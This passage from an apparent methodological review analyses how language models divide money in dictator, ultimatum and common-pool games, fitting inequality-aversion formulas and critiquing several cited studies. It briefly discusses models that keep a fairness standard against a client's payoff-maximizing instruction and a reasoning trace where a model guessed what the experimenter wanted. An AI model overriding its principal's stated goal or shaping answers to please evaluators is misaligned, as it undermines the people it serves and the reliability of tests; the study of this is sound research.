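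Another option is to multiply the gift, which changes the stakes without adding a story. Zhang and colleagues wrote two such prompts, in which each dollar the model gives up is worth 25 cents or 4 dollars to the other player. The table shows how many of 100 dollars a divider would give up under four simple rules.

| Rule | Each dollar becomes $0.25 | Each dollar stays $1 | Each dollar becomes $4 |
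|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give up half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Make the payoffs equal | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Make the total as large as possible | 0 | any amount | 100 |

In the ordinary game, a model with 100 dollars gives away 50 whether its rule is to give half or to equalize payoffs. When gifts are multiplied by four, a model that always gives half still gives up 50 dollars, leaving 50 for itself and 200 for the other player. A model that equalizes payoffs gives up 20, and each player gets 80.

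Zhang and colleagues used these prompts to test whether changes they had made inside the model carried over to new games. The prompts don't assign the model a generous or selfish character, so they can't be used to measure an instruction's effect without changes, but an experimenter could easily add the three instructions.

### A formula for inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues went beyond averages and fitted a formula to the models' offers. It assigns a value to every possible offer and assumes that a model tends to choose offers with higher values. They adapted it from a theory of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If p is the share of the money that the divider gives away, the value of the offer is:

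> v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the divider keeps. The second applies when the divider keeps more than half, and α is the penalty for each unit of the divider's lead over the recipient, which is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The third applies when the recipient gets more than half, and β is the penalty for each unit by which the divider falls behind.

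If α is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and an even split is worth 0.5, so the divider gives nothing. If α is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 0.4, so the divider prefers the even split.

The dividing line is at exactly 0.5. For offers below half, the formula simplifies to:

> v(p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p

When α is greater than 0.5, the value rises with the offer until the split is even. When α is less than 0.5, the value falls as the offer rises, so the best offer is nothing. Beyond an even split, the value always falls if β is positive, because the divider loses money and also falls behind. An offer of 22 percent is therefore never the single best choice. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, mention this prediction of either nothing or an even split as a weakness of the original theory, since people often choose something in between.

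Cook and colleagues allowed for intermediate offers by adding random noise. The probability of an offer is then proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ sets the amount of noise. The divider almost always makes the offer with the highest v(p) when λ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when λ is large. The log odds of an even split against giving nothing are (α − 0.5)/λ.

The researchers report the natural logarithm of α for nine models. The table converts their estimates back to ordinary numbers.

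| Model | ln α | α |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.303 | 3.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.950 | 2.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.840 | 2.32 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.705 | 2.02 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.596 | 1.81 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.490 | 1.63 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.423 | 1.53 |
| Phi 4 | 0.394 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.755 | 0.17 |

Maverick is the only model in the table with an α below 0.5. Gemma 3 is missing because it gave nothing every time, and the method needs some variation in the answers. The estimate for Scout is very imprecise, with α ranging from about 1.1 to 6.2 within one standard error.

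### Comparing the models with people

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate except Maverick is more averse to inequality than people are. They take their human figure, ln α = −0.86 (an α of about 0.42), from Nunnari and Pozzi's review of 85 estimates.

This comparison seems to use the wrong human figure. Nunnari and Pozzi follow the original notation, in which α is the penalty for being behind (envy) and β is the penalty for being ahead (guilt), but Cook and colleagues swap the letters. The human figure Cook and colleagues quote nearly matches the average for envy, 0.426, but their α measures guilt, for which the human average is 0.290. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), Nunnari and Pozzi expanded the review to 289 estimates, and the average for guilt rose to 0.331. Either guilt average widens the gap between people and most of the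 models. The human average is still an imperfect benchmark for a dictator game because it combines results from different tasks, and guilt estimates tend to be higher when people decide alone than when they play against someone who can respond.

A person with an α of about 0.3 should give nothing, yet people give 28 percent on average. Part of the explanation is that an average α, like an average gift, combines people who differ. Fehr and Schmidt originally proposed that 30 percent of people have a guilt penalty of 0, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. The average is 0.315, and if everyone had that penalty, no one would give anything. But in the mixed population, the 40 percent with a penalty above 0.5 would give half, so the average gift would be 20 percent. A single α fitted to a language model's answers under many wordings can mislead in the same way.

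A divider with an α greater than 1 would be willing to destroy its own money just to reduce its lead, even if the recipient got none of it. Losing a dollar takes one unit of value from the divider, but narrowing the lead by a dollar adds α units. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out an α this high as implausible. Every model in the table except Maverick has an α well over 1, but the game gave them no way to throw money away, so nobody knows whether they would.

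There is a more basic reason not to take the size of these estimates literally. The share that the divider keeps can be rewritten in terms of the two gaps:

> 1 − p = 0.5 + 0.5·max(1 − 2p, 0) − 0.5·max(2p − 1, 0)

Substituting this into the formula gives:

> v(p) = 0.5 − (α − 0.5)·max(1 − 2p, 0) − (β + 0.5)·max(2p − 1, 0)

The probabilities of the offers therefore depend only on (α − 0.5)/λ and (β + 0.5)/λ, so the offers can determine these two ratios but not α, β and λ separately. For example, a divider with α = 1, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 chooses each offer with the same probability as one with α = 2, β = 2.5 and λ = 0.75. Without outside information about λ, the offers can show whether α is above or below 0.5, but not by how much.

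Cook and colleagues estimated all three unknowns from the same game. Their results support the view that most of the models lean toward an even split and that Maverick leans toward giving nothing. They don't establish that OLMo 2 is more than twice as averse to inequality as Phi 4, or that most of the models are several times as averse to it as people are.

Multiplied gifts would solve this problem too. If each dollar given becomes m dollars, the divider's lead is 1 − (1 + m)p, and a divider that makes no random errors equalizes the payoffs when α is greater than 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 0.8 when m is 0.25, 0.5 in the ordinary game, and 0.2 when m is 4. If a model gives nothing in the ordinary game but equalizes the payoffs when gifts are multiplied by four, its α must be between 0.2 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10, which would add thresholds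 of about 0.91, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.09. When the choices are noisy, researchers can estimate both α and λ by comparing how strongly the model leans toward equal payoffs under different multipliers, if the amount of noise stays the same.

### Adding a weight for the principal's payoff

So far the formula has no place for an instruction. The simplest way to add one is to put a weight, w, on the money that the principal receives:

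> v(p) = w(1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The analyst can set w to 1 in the neutral condition, which only fixes the unit of measurement. An even split is now the best offer when α is greater than w/2. Suppose that α is 0.8. Under the neutral instruction, the threshold is 0.5, so the model gives Daniel half. Now suppose that Maria's request for the most money raises w to 2 and leaves α unchanged. The threshold rises to 1, and the model gives Daniel nothing because Maria's payoff now outweighs its aversion to inequality.

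Choices from a single condition cannot separate w from α, because they depend on the relative size of the two. A model with w = 1 and α = 0.3 gives nothing, and so does a model with w = 2 and α = 0.6. If β and λ are also twice as large for the second model, the two choose every offer equally often. The payoff-maximizing condition alone therefore can't distinguish a model that puts little weight on equality from one that puts more weight on both equality and its client's payoff.

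A second condition lets the analyst eliminate α. The log odds of an even split against giving nothing are (α − 0.5)/λ under the neutral instruction and (α − w/2)/λ under the payoff-maximizing one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (w − 1)/(2λ), which is the increase in the principal's weight, measured relative to the noise.

As an illustration, if Llama had only ever given 50 dollars or nothing, its averages would imply that it gave half with a probability of 92.8 percent under the neutral prompt and 44.2 percent under the selfish one. The log odds are 2.56 and −0.23, a difference of 2.79. If λ is 0.2, α is about 1.0 and the selfish prompt raised w from 1 to about 2.1. If λ is 0.5, α is about 1.8 and w rose to about 3.8. Both sets of values fit the figures perfectly, so the data determine the difference of 2.79 but not the size of w.

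The calculation also assumes that the instruction changed w but not α. This is a reasonable starting point for a request to earn Maria as much as possible, but doubtful for the word "selfish", which may instead make the model act as if it cared less about inequality. With λ at 0.2 and w fixed at 1, a fall in α from about 1.0 to 0.45 would explain the same two averages equally well.

Multiplied gifts can separate these explanations. The logarithm of the odds of equal payoffs against giving nothing is:

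> (α − w/(1 + m))/λ

If an instruction lowers α, this quantity falls by the same amount for every multiplier. If the instruction raises w, the quantity falls 2.5 times as much in the ordinary game as when gifts are multiplied by four, because w is divided by 2 in the first case and by 5 in the second. This prediction assumes that λ is the same in all conditions. An explicit instruction may well make a model's answers more consistent. λ would then fall too, and the analyst would have to estimate it separately for each condition.

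An experimenter with data from all three instructions, several wordings and at least two multipliers could fit all the data jointly. The simplest fit would use the same α, β and λ throughout and a separate w for each instruction. If it fits poorly, also letting α vary between instructions would show whether the instructions change how the language model responds to inequality itself.

### Dictators without a client

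A limited search of work from 2026 found no dictator-game study that tests a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and has a named user state a goal. Several recent studies partly fit this description.

In the dictator game in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the proposer divides 100 tokens between "self and recipient", so the model plays for itself. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) carefully compares a neutral condition with a treatment, using sums from 5 to 15 dollars and several equivalent wordings, but the treatment is induced sadness rather than an instruction about how to divide the money. Both methods of inducing sadness increased giving in models that reason before they answer. In this game too, the model keeps whatever it doesn't give away, and the paper's sample prompt mentions no client.

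*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measures the norms that people apply to models acting on someone's behalf in dictator and ultimatum games, not the choices the models make. Its results could help an experimenter decide what a client would consider acceptable, but they can't show how much a client's instruction changes the division.

Some of the disguised dictator games that Cook and colleagues wrote have a real beneficiary. In one, a user returns from Japan with yen and asks what discount to offer an acquaintance who wants to buy them. If the acquaintance refuses, the user can exchange the yen at full value at no extra cost, so any discount is a gift. The user doesn't say whether they want to be generous or to get the best price, which makes the game close to a neutral condition with the user as principal.

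The models' advice varied widely. When the prompt did not ask for a rationale, the estimated discount was about 53 percent for Phi 4, 39 percent for OLMo 2, 16 percent for Phi 4 Reasoning and zero for Gemma 3. Phi 4's advice amounted to giving half the money to an acquaintance. Asking for a rationale lowered OLMo 2's discount to about 17 percent, although the same request had barely changed its offers in the plain dictator game.

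Cook and colleagues did not also test a version of this prompt in which the user asks for as much money as possible. We therefore don't know whether Phi 4 would drop its 53 percent discount in that case, or whether it had misunderstood who would pay for the discount. Adding one sentence that states the user's goal would test the first possibility, and asking the model how much money the user ends up with would test the second.

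## Ultimatum games: generosity that serves the principal

Every dollar the model gives away in a dictator game costs its principal a dollar, but a generous offer in an ultimatum game can earn the principal money, because both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. Offering 40 dollars out of 100 may therefore be the best choice for a principal who wants as much money as possible, depending on how likely the responder is to accept each possible offer.

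### Calculating the best offer

Suppose Daniel can now refuse Maria's offer, and he accepts at the invented rates below. Maria's expected earnings are the amount she keeps multiplied by the probability that Daniel accepts.

| Offer to Daniel | Maria keeps if he accepts | Probability that he accepts | Maria's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 0.50 | $40.00 |
| $30 | $70 | 0.75 | $52.50 |
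| $40 | $60 | 0.95 | $57.00 |
| $50 | $50 | 1.00 | $50.00 |

Of these offers, 40 dollars earns Maria the most on average. If she has asked for as much money as possible, a model that offers 40 is following her instructions, and its offer is no evidence that it cares about Daniel. An offer of 50 earns her 7 dollars less on average, so it may be a sign of fairness. An offer of 20 looks greedy, but it earns her 17 dollars less than an offer of 40.

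An even split can also be the best offer. If Daniel is certain to accept 50 dollars, an offer of 40 earns Maria more on average only if he would accept it more than about 83 percent of the time. A model that expects him to accept it 80 percent of the time should therefore offer 50. Offers above half are harder to justify. An offer of 70 leaves Maria with 30 dollars at most, so it beats an even split only if Daniel would accept 50 dollars less than 60 percent of the time.

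Maria might prefer a guaranteed 50 dollars to a 95 percent chance of 60, but only if she dislikes risk quite strongly. Even if the value of money to her rises only with its square root, offering 40 is still better than offering 50 (0.95 × √60 is about 7.4, while √50 is about 7.1). An experimenter can remove this uncertainty by having Maria ask for the highest average earnings over many games, each with a different stranger.

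### Separating strategy from generosity

An offer of 50 dollars under a payoff-maximizing instruction could reflect a preference for fairness or an overestimate of the risk that Daniel will refuse. To distinguish them, the analyst needs to know what the model expects Daniel to do. The experimenter can state the acceptance rates in the prompt, which fixes the best offer but turns the game into an arithmetic problem. The experimenter can also ask the model how likely a responder is to accept each offer, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence the choice, and compare the model's offer with the best one under its own estimates. Because a model's estimates in one conversation may not guide its offer in another, it is worth using both methods.

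The share of the gap closed is calculated as in the dictator game, except that the benchmark is the best offer instead of zero. A model that offers 50 dollars under the neutral instruction and 42 under the payoff-maximizing one has closed 80 percent of the gap to the best offer of 40. A model that offers 20 by default should respond to the same instruction by offering more, which lets an experimenter separate obedience from greed. If Daniel accepts 50 dollars with probability 0.6 and 60 dollars with probability 0.9, these offers earn Maria an average of 30 and 36 dollars. An obedient model would prefer 60 to 50, while one committed to equal shares would stay at 50.

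Some models may reach the benchmark without any instruction. An ultimatum offer is a gamble, and *Sparks of Rationality* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasoned before answering, chose between gambles and sure sums much as a maximizer would. Without being told to maximize, it switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. If such a model offers 40 dollars under both instructions, its instruction effect is zero, but that doesn't show it ignores instructions.

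The other essential comparison is with a dictator game, in which the experimenter gives the same model the same instruction and the only difference is that Daniel can't refuse. The dictator gift estimates what the model gives without the threat of refusal, and the ultimatum offer minus that gift estimates its strategic giving. People offer an average of 40 percent in ultimatum games and give an average of 28 percent in dictator games, which suggests about 12 percentage points of strategic giving, though the two figures come from different experiments.

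Subtracting a model's dictator gift from its ultimatum offer can miss its understanding that a low offer may be rejected. A model that gives 50 dollars as a dictator has little reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, since responders almost always accept an even split. If it offers 50 dollars again, the difference is zero even if the model understands that Daniel might refuse less.

### Ten models in both games

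In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in both games with sums from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They collected up to 300 answers per model for each sum in each game. In half of the trials, they told the model that it already owned 493 rupees. The table shows their results averaged across the five sums, with equal weight for each.

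| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
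| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

Some of the model names may be wrong. The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

Polachek and colleagues call the first five models strategically sophisticated and conclude that the other five fail to distinguish between the games. But GPT-4 did distinguish between them, since it gave more than twice as much when the other player could not refuse. It is unclear why it gave more in that case, when a strategic player would give less.

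The prompts may be partly responsible. They come from a 2011 field experiment in India, whose designers worded the instructions to draw out low offers. Both prompts include a statement that the lowest offer will earn the proposer the most money. In the ultimatum prompt, this applies only if the responder wants nothing but money, and the prompt contains a fairly long argument that such a responder should accept any positive amount. The difference between the games therefore reflects both the risk of refusal and an extra argument against generosity. That argument probably lowers the estimates of strategic giving, which makes the positive differences for Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 more convincing than the negative ones.

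The prompts also make it hard to infer a baseline disposition from the results. They tell the model to respond "as if you are human" and that it keeps the money it earns, so the model plays for a fictional person and has no client. They explain how to earn the most but don't instruct the model to do it. When GPT-4 gave away nearly half in the dictator game, it therefore went against a strong hint but didn't disobey an instruction, and it may have been giving what it thought a person would give.

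The estimates are also sensitive to the stakes and the prompt's wording. GPT-5.1's strategic giving fell from about 30 percentage points when the sum was 2,000 rupees to 1.4 when it was 200,000, almost entirely because its dictator gift rose from 12.7 to 46.8 percent. A second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated the request to respond as a human just before the answer. According to the paper's regressions, this raised offers by about 30 points for Kimi and 21 points for Opus. For Opus, the effect was larger than that of removing the responder's power to refuse.

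DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of strategic giving. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and although its most common ultimatum offer was 1 rupee, it often offered more. In one published reasoning trace, it wrote that people often refuse offers below 20 percent and chose to offer 5 rupees out of 20. In another, it wrote that the instructions were pushing it toward 1 rupee and weighed this against the request to answer as a human. The second trace suggests that it was partly trying to work out which answer the experimenter wanted.

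### Advising a client on what to offer

In half of the proposer prompts in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a user explains that they must divide a sum with someone else and asks, "How much should I propose and why?" In the other half, the model divides the money on its own behalf. The other player is either a person or another AI, and the sum ranges from 10 to 10,000 dollars. Six models answered each version 50 times. As responders, the models stated the lowest share that they would accept or that the user should accept. The table gives each model's averages over all versions.

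| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

No prompt states a goal, so the versions with a user are close to a neutral condition with a real principal. Comparing them with the other versions gives an estimate of the effect of having a principal. Four of the six models offered less when advising a person. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, offering an estimated 92 percent to another AI when it played for itself and 20 percent when it advised a user. This is better evidence of a role effect than Cook and colleagues' adviser comparison, in which only the adviser prompt mentioned a goal, although the wording here still changes in other ways. The comparison can't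 measure the effect of instructions, because no user asks for as much money as possible.

Some of the very generous offers could be mistakes. The models had to fill in one amount to "keep" and another to "distribute", and the researchers discarded answers that did not add up to the total. This removed arithmetic errors but not answers in which a model swapped the two amounts.

The models mostly explained generous offers by citing the risk of refusal. Mistral advised one user to keep 1 dollar and offer 9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of ending up with something. This is poor advice for a user who wants the most money, since it beats an even split only if the AI would reject a 5-dollar offer more than 80 percent of the time. It makes more sense if the user mainly wants to avoid leaving with nothing, which no prompt rules out.

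Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be helpful and polite had overcorrected them. In a revised abstract, they instead emphasize that the seemingly altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". The models' stated reasons support this reading, but the researchers warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Some explanations refer to "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although the players meet only once. A better test would be to tell the model that the responder is certain to accept an even split. If the model still offers more than half, the risk of refusal can't be the reason.

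### How much money the offers lose

Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much of the proposer's best possible payoff each model forgoes. They assume that a person accepts offers of at least 25 percent and refuses lower ones. A proposer can then keep at most 75 percent, so an even split forgoes a third of the possible payoff. With the invented acceptance rates for Daniel, an even split forgoes only 7 dollars out of 57, or about 12 percent. The estimated loss from an even split therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about the responder.

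A model can lose most of the payoff by offering too little as well as by offering too much. When the models advised one person on what to offer another, Gemma 3 lost 100 percent of the possible payoff and GPT-5 mini about 92 percent, because their offers were usually below the 25 percent threshold. GPT-5 mini came closest to the game-theoretic prediction, but its advice would have earned its client almost nothing from responders like these. A chart of forgone payoffs puts it near a model that gives away 90 percent.

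For games against an AI, the assumed acceptance threshold is the model's own average minimum as a responder. The DeepSeek model advised users to offer an AI about 10 percent, but when it responded to a person's offer, its minimum ranged from about 27 percent of 10 dollars to 13 percent of 10,000 dollars. It would therefore have rejected the offer it recommended every time, so its forgone payoff is 100 percent.

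Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models "clearly do not seek to maximize expected payoff". Nobody asked the models to do so, so this conclusion is about their defaults, not their ability to follow an instruction. It is uncertain even for defaults, because a model that tried to maximize its payoff but had mistaken beliefs about responders could lose just as much. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

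### Why refusals are clearer evidence

Now suppose that Daniel makes the offer and Maria's model responds. In a game played once, the best answer doesn't depend on what the model believes about Daniel, because accepting any positive amount earns Maria more than refusing it. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of theories of social behavior, calls refusals of low offers "impossible to reconcile with a theory of payoff maximization". If Maria has asked for as much money as possible and the model refuses 10 dollars out of 100, it has cost her 10 dollars for no strategic reason. Such a refusal is clearer evidence of a fairness disposition than any offer, because a high offer could always be an attempt to avoid refusal.

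To rule out other explanations for a refusal, the prompt should state that Maria and Daniel will never deal with each other again and that nobody else will learn of the answer. Otherwise, refusing could build a useful reputation. A comprehension question can check that the model knows that a refusal leaves Maria with nothing. Even then, a refusal may reflect a wish to punish Daniel, since it takes 90 dollars away from him, or imitation of the people in published experiments, rather than kindness.

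Accepting a low offer under the payoff-maximizing instruction is much less informative, because an obedient model would accept it regardless of its default. Identifying the default again requires the neutral condition. If a model demands at least 30 dollars under the neutral instruction but accepts 1 dollar under the payoff-maximizing one, its default changes when instructed, as in the studies that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reviews. If it still demands 30 dollars, it is putting its standard of fairness, or some other rule, ahead of its client's wishes.

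Researchers measure refusals in several ways. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for its minimum acceptable offer, which takes only one question. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) has the model accept or refuse a specific offer out of 100 tokens. It has a neutral condition and a fairness persona, but no client who wants the most money. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each game 100 times and records the switching point, the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. Recording the acceptance rate at every offer is more informative still, and it lets the analyst calculate the best offer to that model.

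In Araujo and Uhlig's responder prompts, the user asks for the lowest share to accept but again states no goal. Acting for a person lowered the minimum by about 11 points for DeepSeek, 10 for Llama 3.3 and less than 4 for Gemma, GPT-5 mini and Mistral, but raised it by about 30 points for Llama 3.2. With Mistral's average minimum of 46.7 percent, a client would turn down 40 dollars out of 100. That minimum may reflect a standard of fairness, or Mistral may have treated the question as a request for haggling advice, where a firm minimum can help.

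Another check is whether a model would accept the offers it makes. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a study of why people refuse offers, cites earlier evidence that responders are more likely to refuse an offer lower than the one they would have proposed. In the paper's theoretical model, people who care enough about what would happen if everyone acted as they do never offer less than they would accept. The DeepSeek model advised offering 10 percent, which it would not accept itself, though it was advising a person as proposer and playing for itself as responder.

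### Giving the model a selfish character

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assigned trait changes both offers and refusals. The trait was the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own gain at others' expense. Each of 17 open models played a person at one of five levels, from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. Proposers divided 40 euros either evenly or with 32 for themselves and 8 for the other player. Responders accepted or refused the 8 euros.

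Models chose the even split 91 percent of the time at the trait's least selfish level and 17 percent at its most selfish. Among people grouped by their scores on the same trait, the rate fell from 90 to 34 percent. When models were responders, their acceptance rate rose from 69 percent at the lowest level to 92 percent in the middle, then fell to 75 percent at the highest. Their stated reasons became steadily more self-interested in both roles, even though acceptance did not change steadily in one direction.

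The unequal offer was also better for a proposer who wanted money. People in the human sample, who played for hypothetical money, accepted the 8 euros 81 percent of the time, so the unequal offer earns an average of 25.92 euros, compared with 20 for the even split. It earns more than the even split whenever responders accept it more than 62.5 percent of the time. A model that knew these rates and was working for a client should have chosen the unequal offer at every level, since the even split earned about 6 euros less. But the prompt didn't give the rates, and a cautious proposer could have expected more refusals.

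The prompt has no client either. It asks the model to represent a person with a certain character, and that fictional person receives the money. The results therefore show how well the models can play a part, not how they would treat a client's request. Ferraz and colleagues also report that models made fair offers 49 percent of the time overall, against 81 percent for people. They describe this as a more selfish baseline, but the models' figure averages over five assigned characters and would change if the researchers had used more of the generous ones. A baseline disposition would have to come from their control condition, which had no character.

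The flat pattern of refusals is hard to interpret because a selfish character has reasons both to accept and to refuse. Someone who wants money takes the 8 euros, while someone spiteful may give them up to hurt the other player. The description of the most selfish level includes enjoying the suffering of others. People who scored higher on the trait refused more often, contrary to the paper's introduction.

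In a follow-up with five models, Ferraz and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity. They explained in the most selfish responder's description that taking 8 euros is better than taking nothing, and described the least selfish responder as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance changed from −0.29 to +0.46. Prompts can evidently change how the models act as responders, but the new ones came close to specifying the answer.

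Under the original descriptions, five of the 17 models accepted the 8 euros every time at every level, as did GPT-5.1 in a smaller test of 200 games. As a proposer, GPT-5.1 had always offered an even split at the two least selfish levels and never at the other three. Yet even when it played a fair-minded person, it never gave up 8 euros to reject an unequal split, so judging by its fair offers alone might overstate that character's attachment to equal shares.

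## Common-pool games: what counts as taking too much

In a common-pool game, the best amount to take depends on what every other member takes, whereas the best offer in an ultimatum game depends on what one responder will accept. If one model takes 18 tokens for its principal and another takes 29, both may be maximizing the principal's expected earnings, but with different predictions of how the other members will behave.

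### Deriving the benchmarks

In the four-player extraction game of Montero-Porras and colleagues, where each member takes up to 30 tokens, the prompt includes a table of what a token earns at various group totals: 1.8 when the group takes 20 tokens, 1.3 at 40, 0.3 at 80 and −0.2 at 100. These values lie on a straight line. If X is the group's total, each token earns:

> 2.3 − 0.025X

A token is therefore worth nothing when the group takes 92, and above that every token loses money.

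The group earns X(2.3 − 0.025X), which is highest when X is 46. If the members split these 46 tokens equally, each takes 11.5 and earns 13.2.

Now suppose that Maria is one of the four members and a model chooses for her. If the other three take Y tokens between them and Maria takes x, she earns x(2.3 − 0.025(x + Y)). One more token adds its own value but also makes all her other tokens worth slightly less. These two effects balance when 2.3 − 0.025Y − 0.05x is zero, which gives:

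> best amount for Maria = 46 − Y/2

If all four members follow this rule, x equals 46 − 1.5x, so each takes 18.4 tokens and earns 8.5. This is the equilibrium, where nobody can earn more by changing their own choice alone. (With whole tokens, some members take 18 and others 19.)

If the other three hold back and take 11.5 tokens each, Maria's best amount rises to 28.75, which earns her 20.7, or 7.4 more than she would earn by taking 11.5 herself. Each of the others then earns about 5 less, because the value of a token falls from 1.15 to 0.72.

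The amount a member should take to maximize the group's earnings also depends on what the others take. The best total is always 46, so the member should take 46 − Y, or nothing if the others have already taken more than 46. The table compares the two goals, with a limit of 30 tokens.

| Each of the others takes | Best for Maria | Maria then earns | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 35.3 | 30 |
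| 11.5 | 28.75 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 23.5 | 13.8 | 1 |
| 18.4 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |

An agent that faithfully maximizes Maria's payoff may thus take almost any amount, depending on how much it expects the others to take. Taking the full 30 tokens is even best for the group if the others take only 5 each. An analyst therefore needs to know what the model expected before describing heavy extraction as hoarding.

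### Fixing or eliciting beliefs

As in the ultimatum game, the experimenter can either state what the others do or ask the model separately what it expects them to do. If the prompt states that each of the others has taken 15 tokens, the model doesn't have to guess, and Maria earns the most by taking 23 or 24.

Running the game several times with different stated amounts for the others is more informative. A model that maximizes Maria's payoff takes less as the others take more, and its best amount falls by 1.5 tokens for every extra token that each of them takes. A model that copies the others takes more when they do. One that takes 30 tokens every time can lower Maria's payoff. If the others take 18.4 each, she earns 5.1 by taking 30, compared with 8.5 by taking 18.4.

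The model's beliefs about what others will take also change the share of the gap it has closed. Suppose a model takes 15 tokens under the neutral instruction and 18 when Maria asks for as much money as possible. If it expects the others to take 18.4 each, its benchmark is 18.4 and it has closed 88 percent of the gap. If it expects them to take 11.5 each, its benchmark is 28.75 and it has closed only 22 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the model's belief can't tell how closely it followed Maria's instruction.

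The neutral results from this game are hard to interpret for the same reason. Montero-Porras and colleagues ran one version without a suggested number, in which the system prompt told the model to make the choice it "most prefer[s]" and named no principal. Of the six amounts they compared (0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30), 30 was the most likely choice for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and 0 was the most likely for GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Some of the 25 possible amounts left out of the comparison may have been more likely.

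Taking 30 maximizes a player's own payoff if it expects the others to take less than about 10.7 tokens each, but the researchers did not ask the models what they expected. Self-interest can't explain taking nothing, since that earns nothing and a single token would always earn something. A model may take nothing out of concern for the others, because it misunderstands the game, or because it treats abstaining as the safe answer. Taking nothing is best for the group only if the others take at least 46 tokens in total.

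People took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round of an earlier experiment that Montero-Porras and colleagues use for comparison. A client playing with three such people would earn the most by taking about 24. If a model takes 30 by default and predicts that the others will behave like these people, an instruction to maximize the client's earnings should make it take less.

### When the pool lasts for several rounds

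In a single round, a member who holds back gives up money for the benefit of others. When the pool regrows, holding back can also increase what that member earns later.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a 20-round game with a renewable pool in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. With four members and a full stock of 16 units, each member can take an eighth or a quarter of the current stock each round. If everyone takes an eighth every round, the stock regrows completely each time and each member receives 2 units per round, or 40 in total. If everyone takes a quarter in the first round, each receives 4 units and the pool is permanently empty.

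Restraint may therefore serve a client who wants as much as possible, but that depends on how the other members behave. Under these rules, a member who always takes a quarter while the other three always take an eighth gets about 46 units, but would get 42 by holding back until the last round. Restraint earns more if the others would respond to heavy extraction by taking more.

The last round is often more informative than earlier ones, because a member who holds back then can't be protecting future income. This is true only if the players know it is the last round and whatever they leave in the pool is worth something to somebody. In the game that Willis and colleagues used, the remaining stock is worthless after round 20, and one member's final extraction doesn't reduce what the others receive in that round. The group therefore earns the most if everyone holds back for 19 rounds and takes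 the larger amount in the last, so taking that amount in round 20 isn't hoarding.

The game in Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gives a clearer test. Four players share a pool of 120 dollars. Each receives one point for every 3 dollars they take, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool at the end of the round. Taking a dollar therefore earns a player a net 1/12 of a point and lowers each other player's score by a quarter of a point. The remaining dollars then double, up to a maximum of 120. In the twelfth and last round, a purely self-interested player takes as much as it can, while one that values everyone's points equally takes nothing. In earlier rounds, both have reason to keep the pool from running out.

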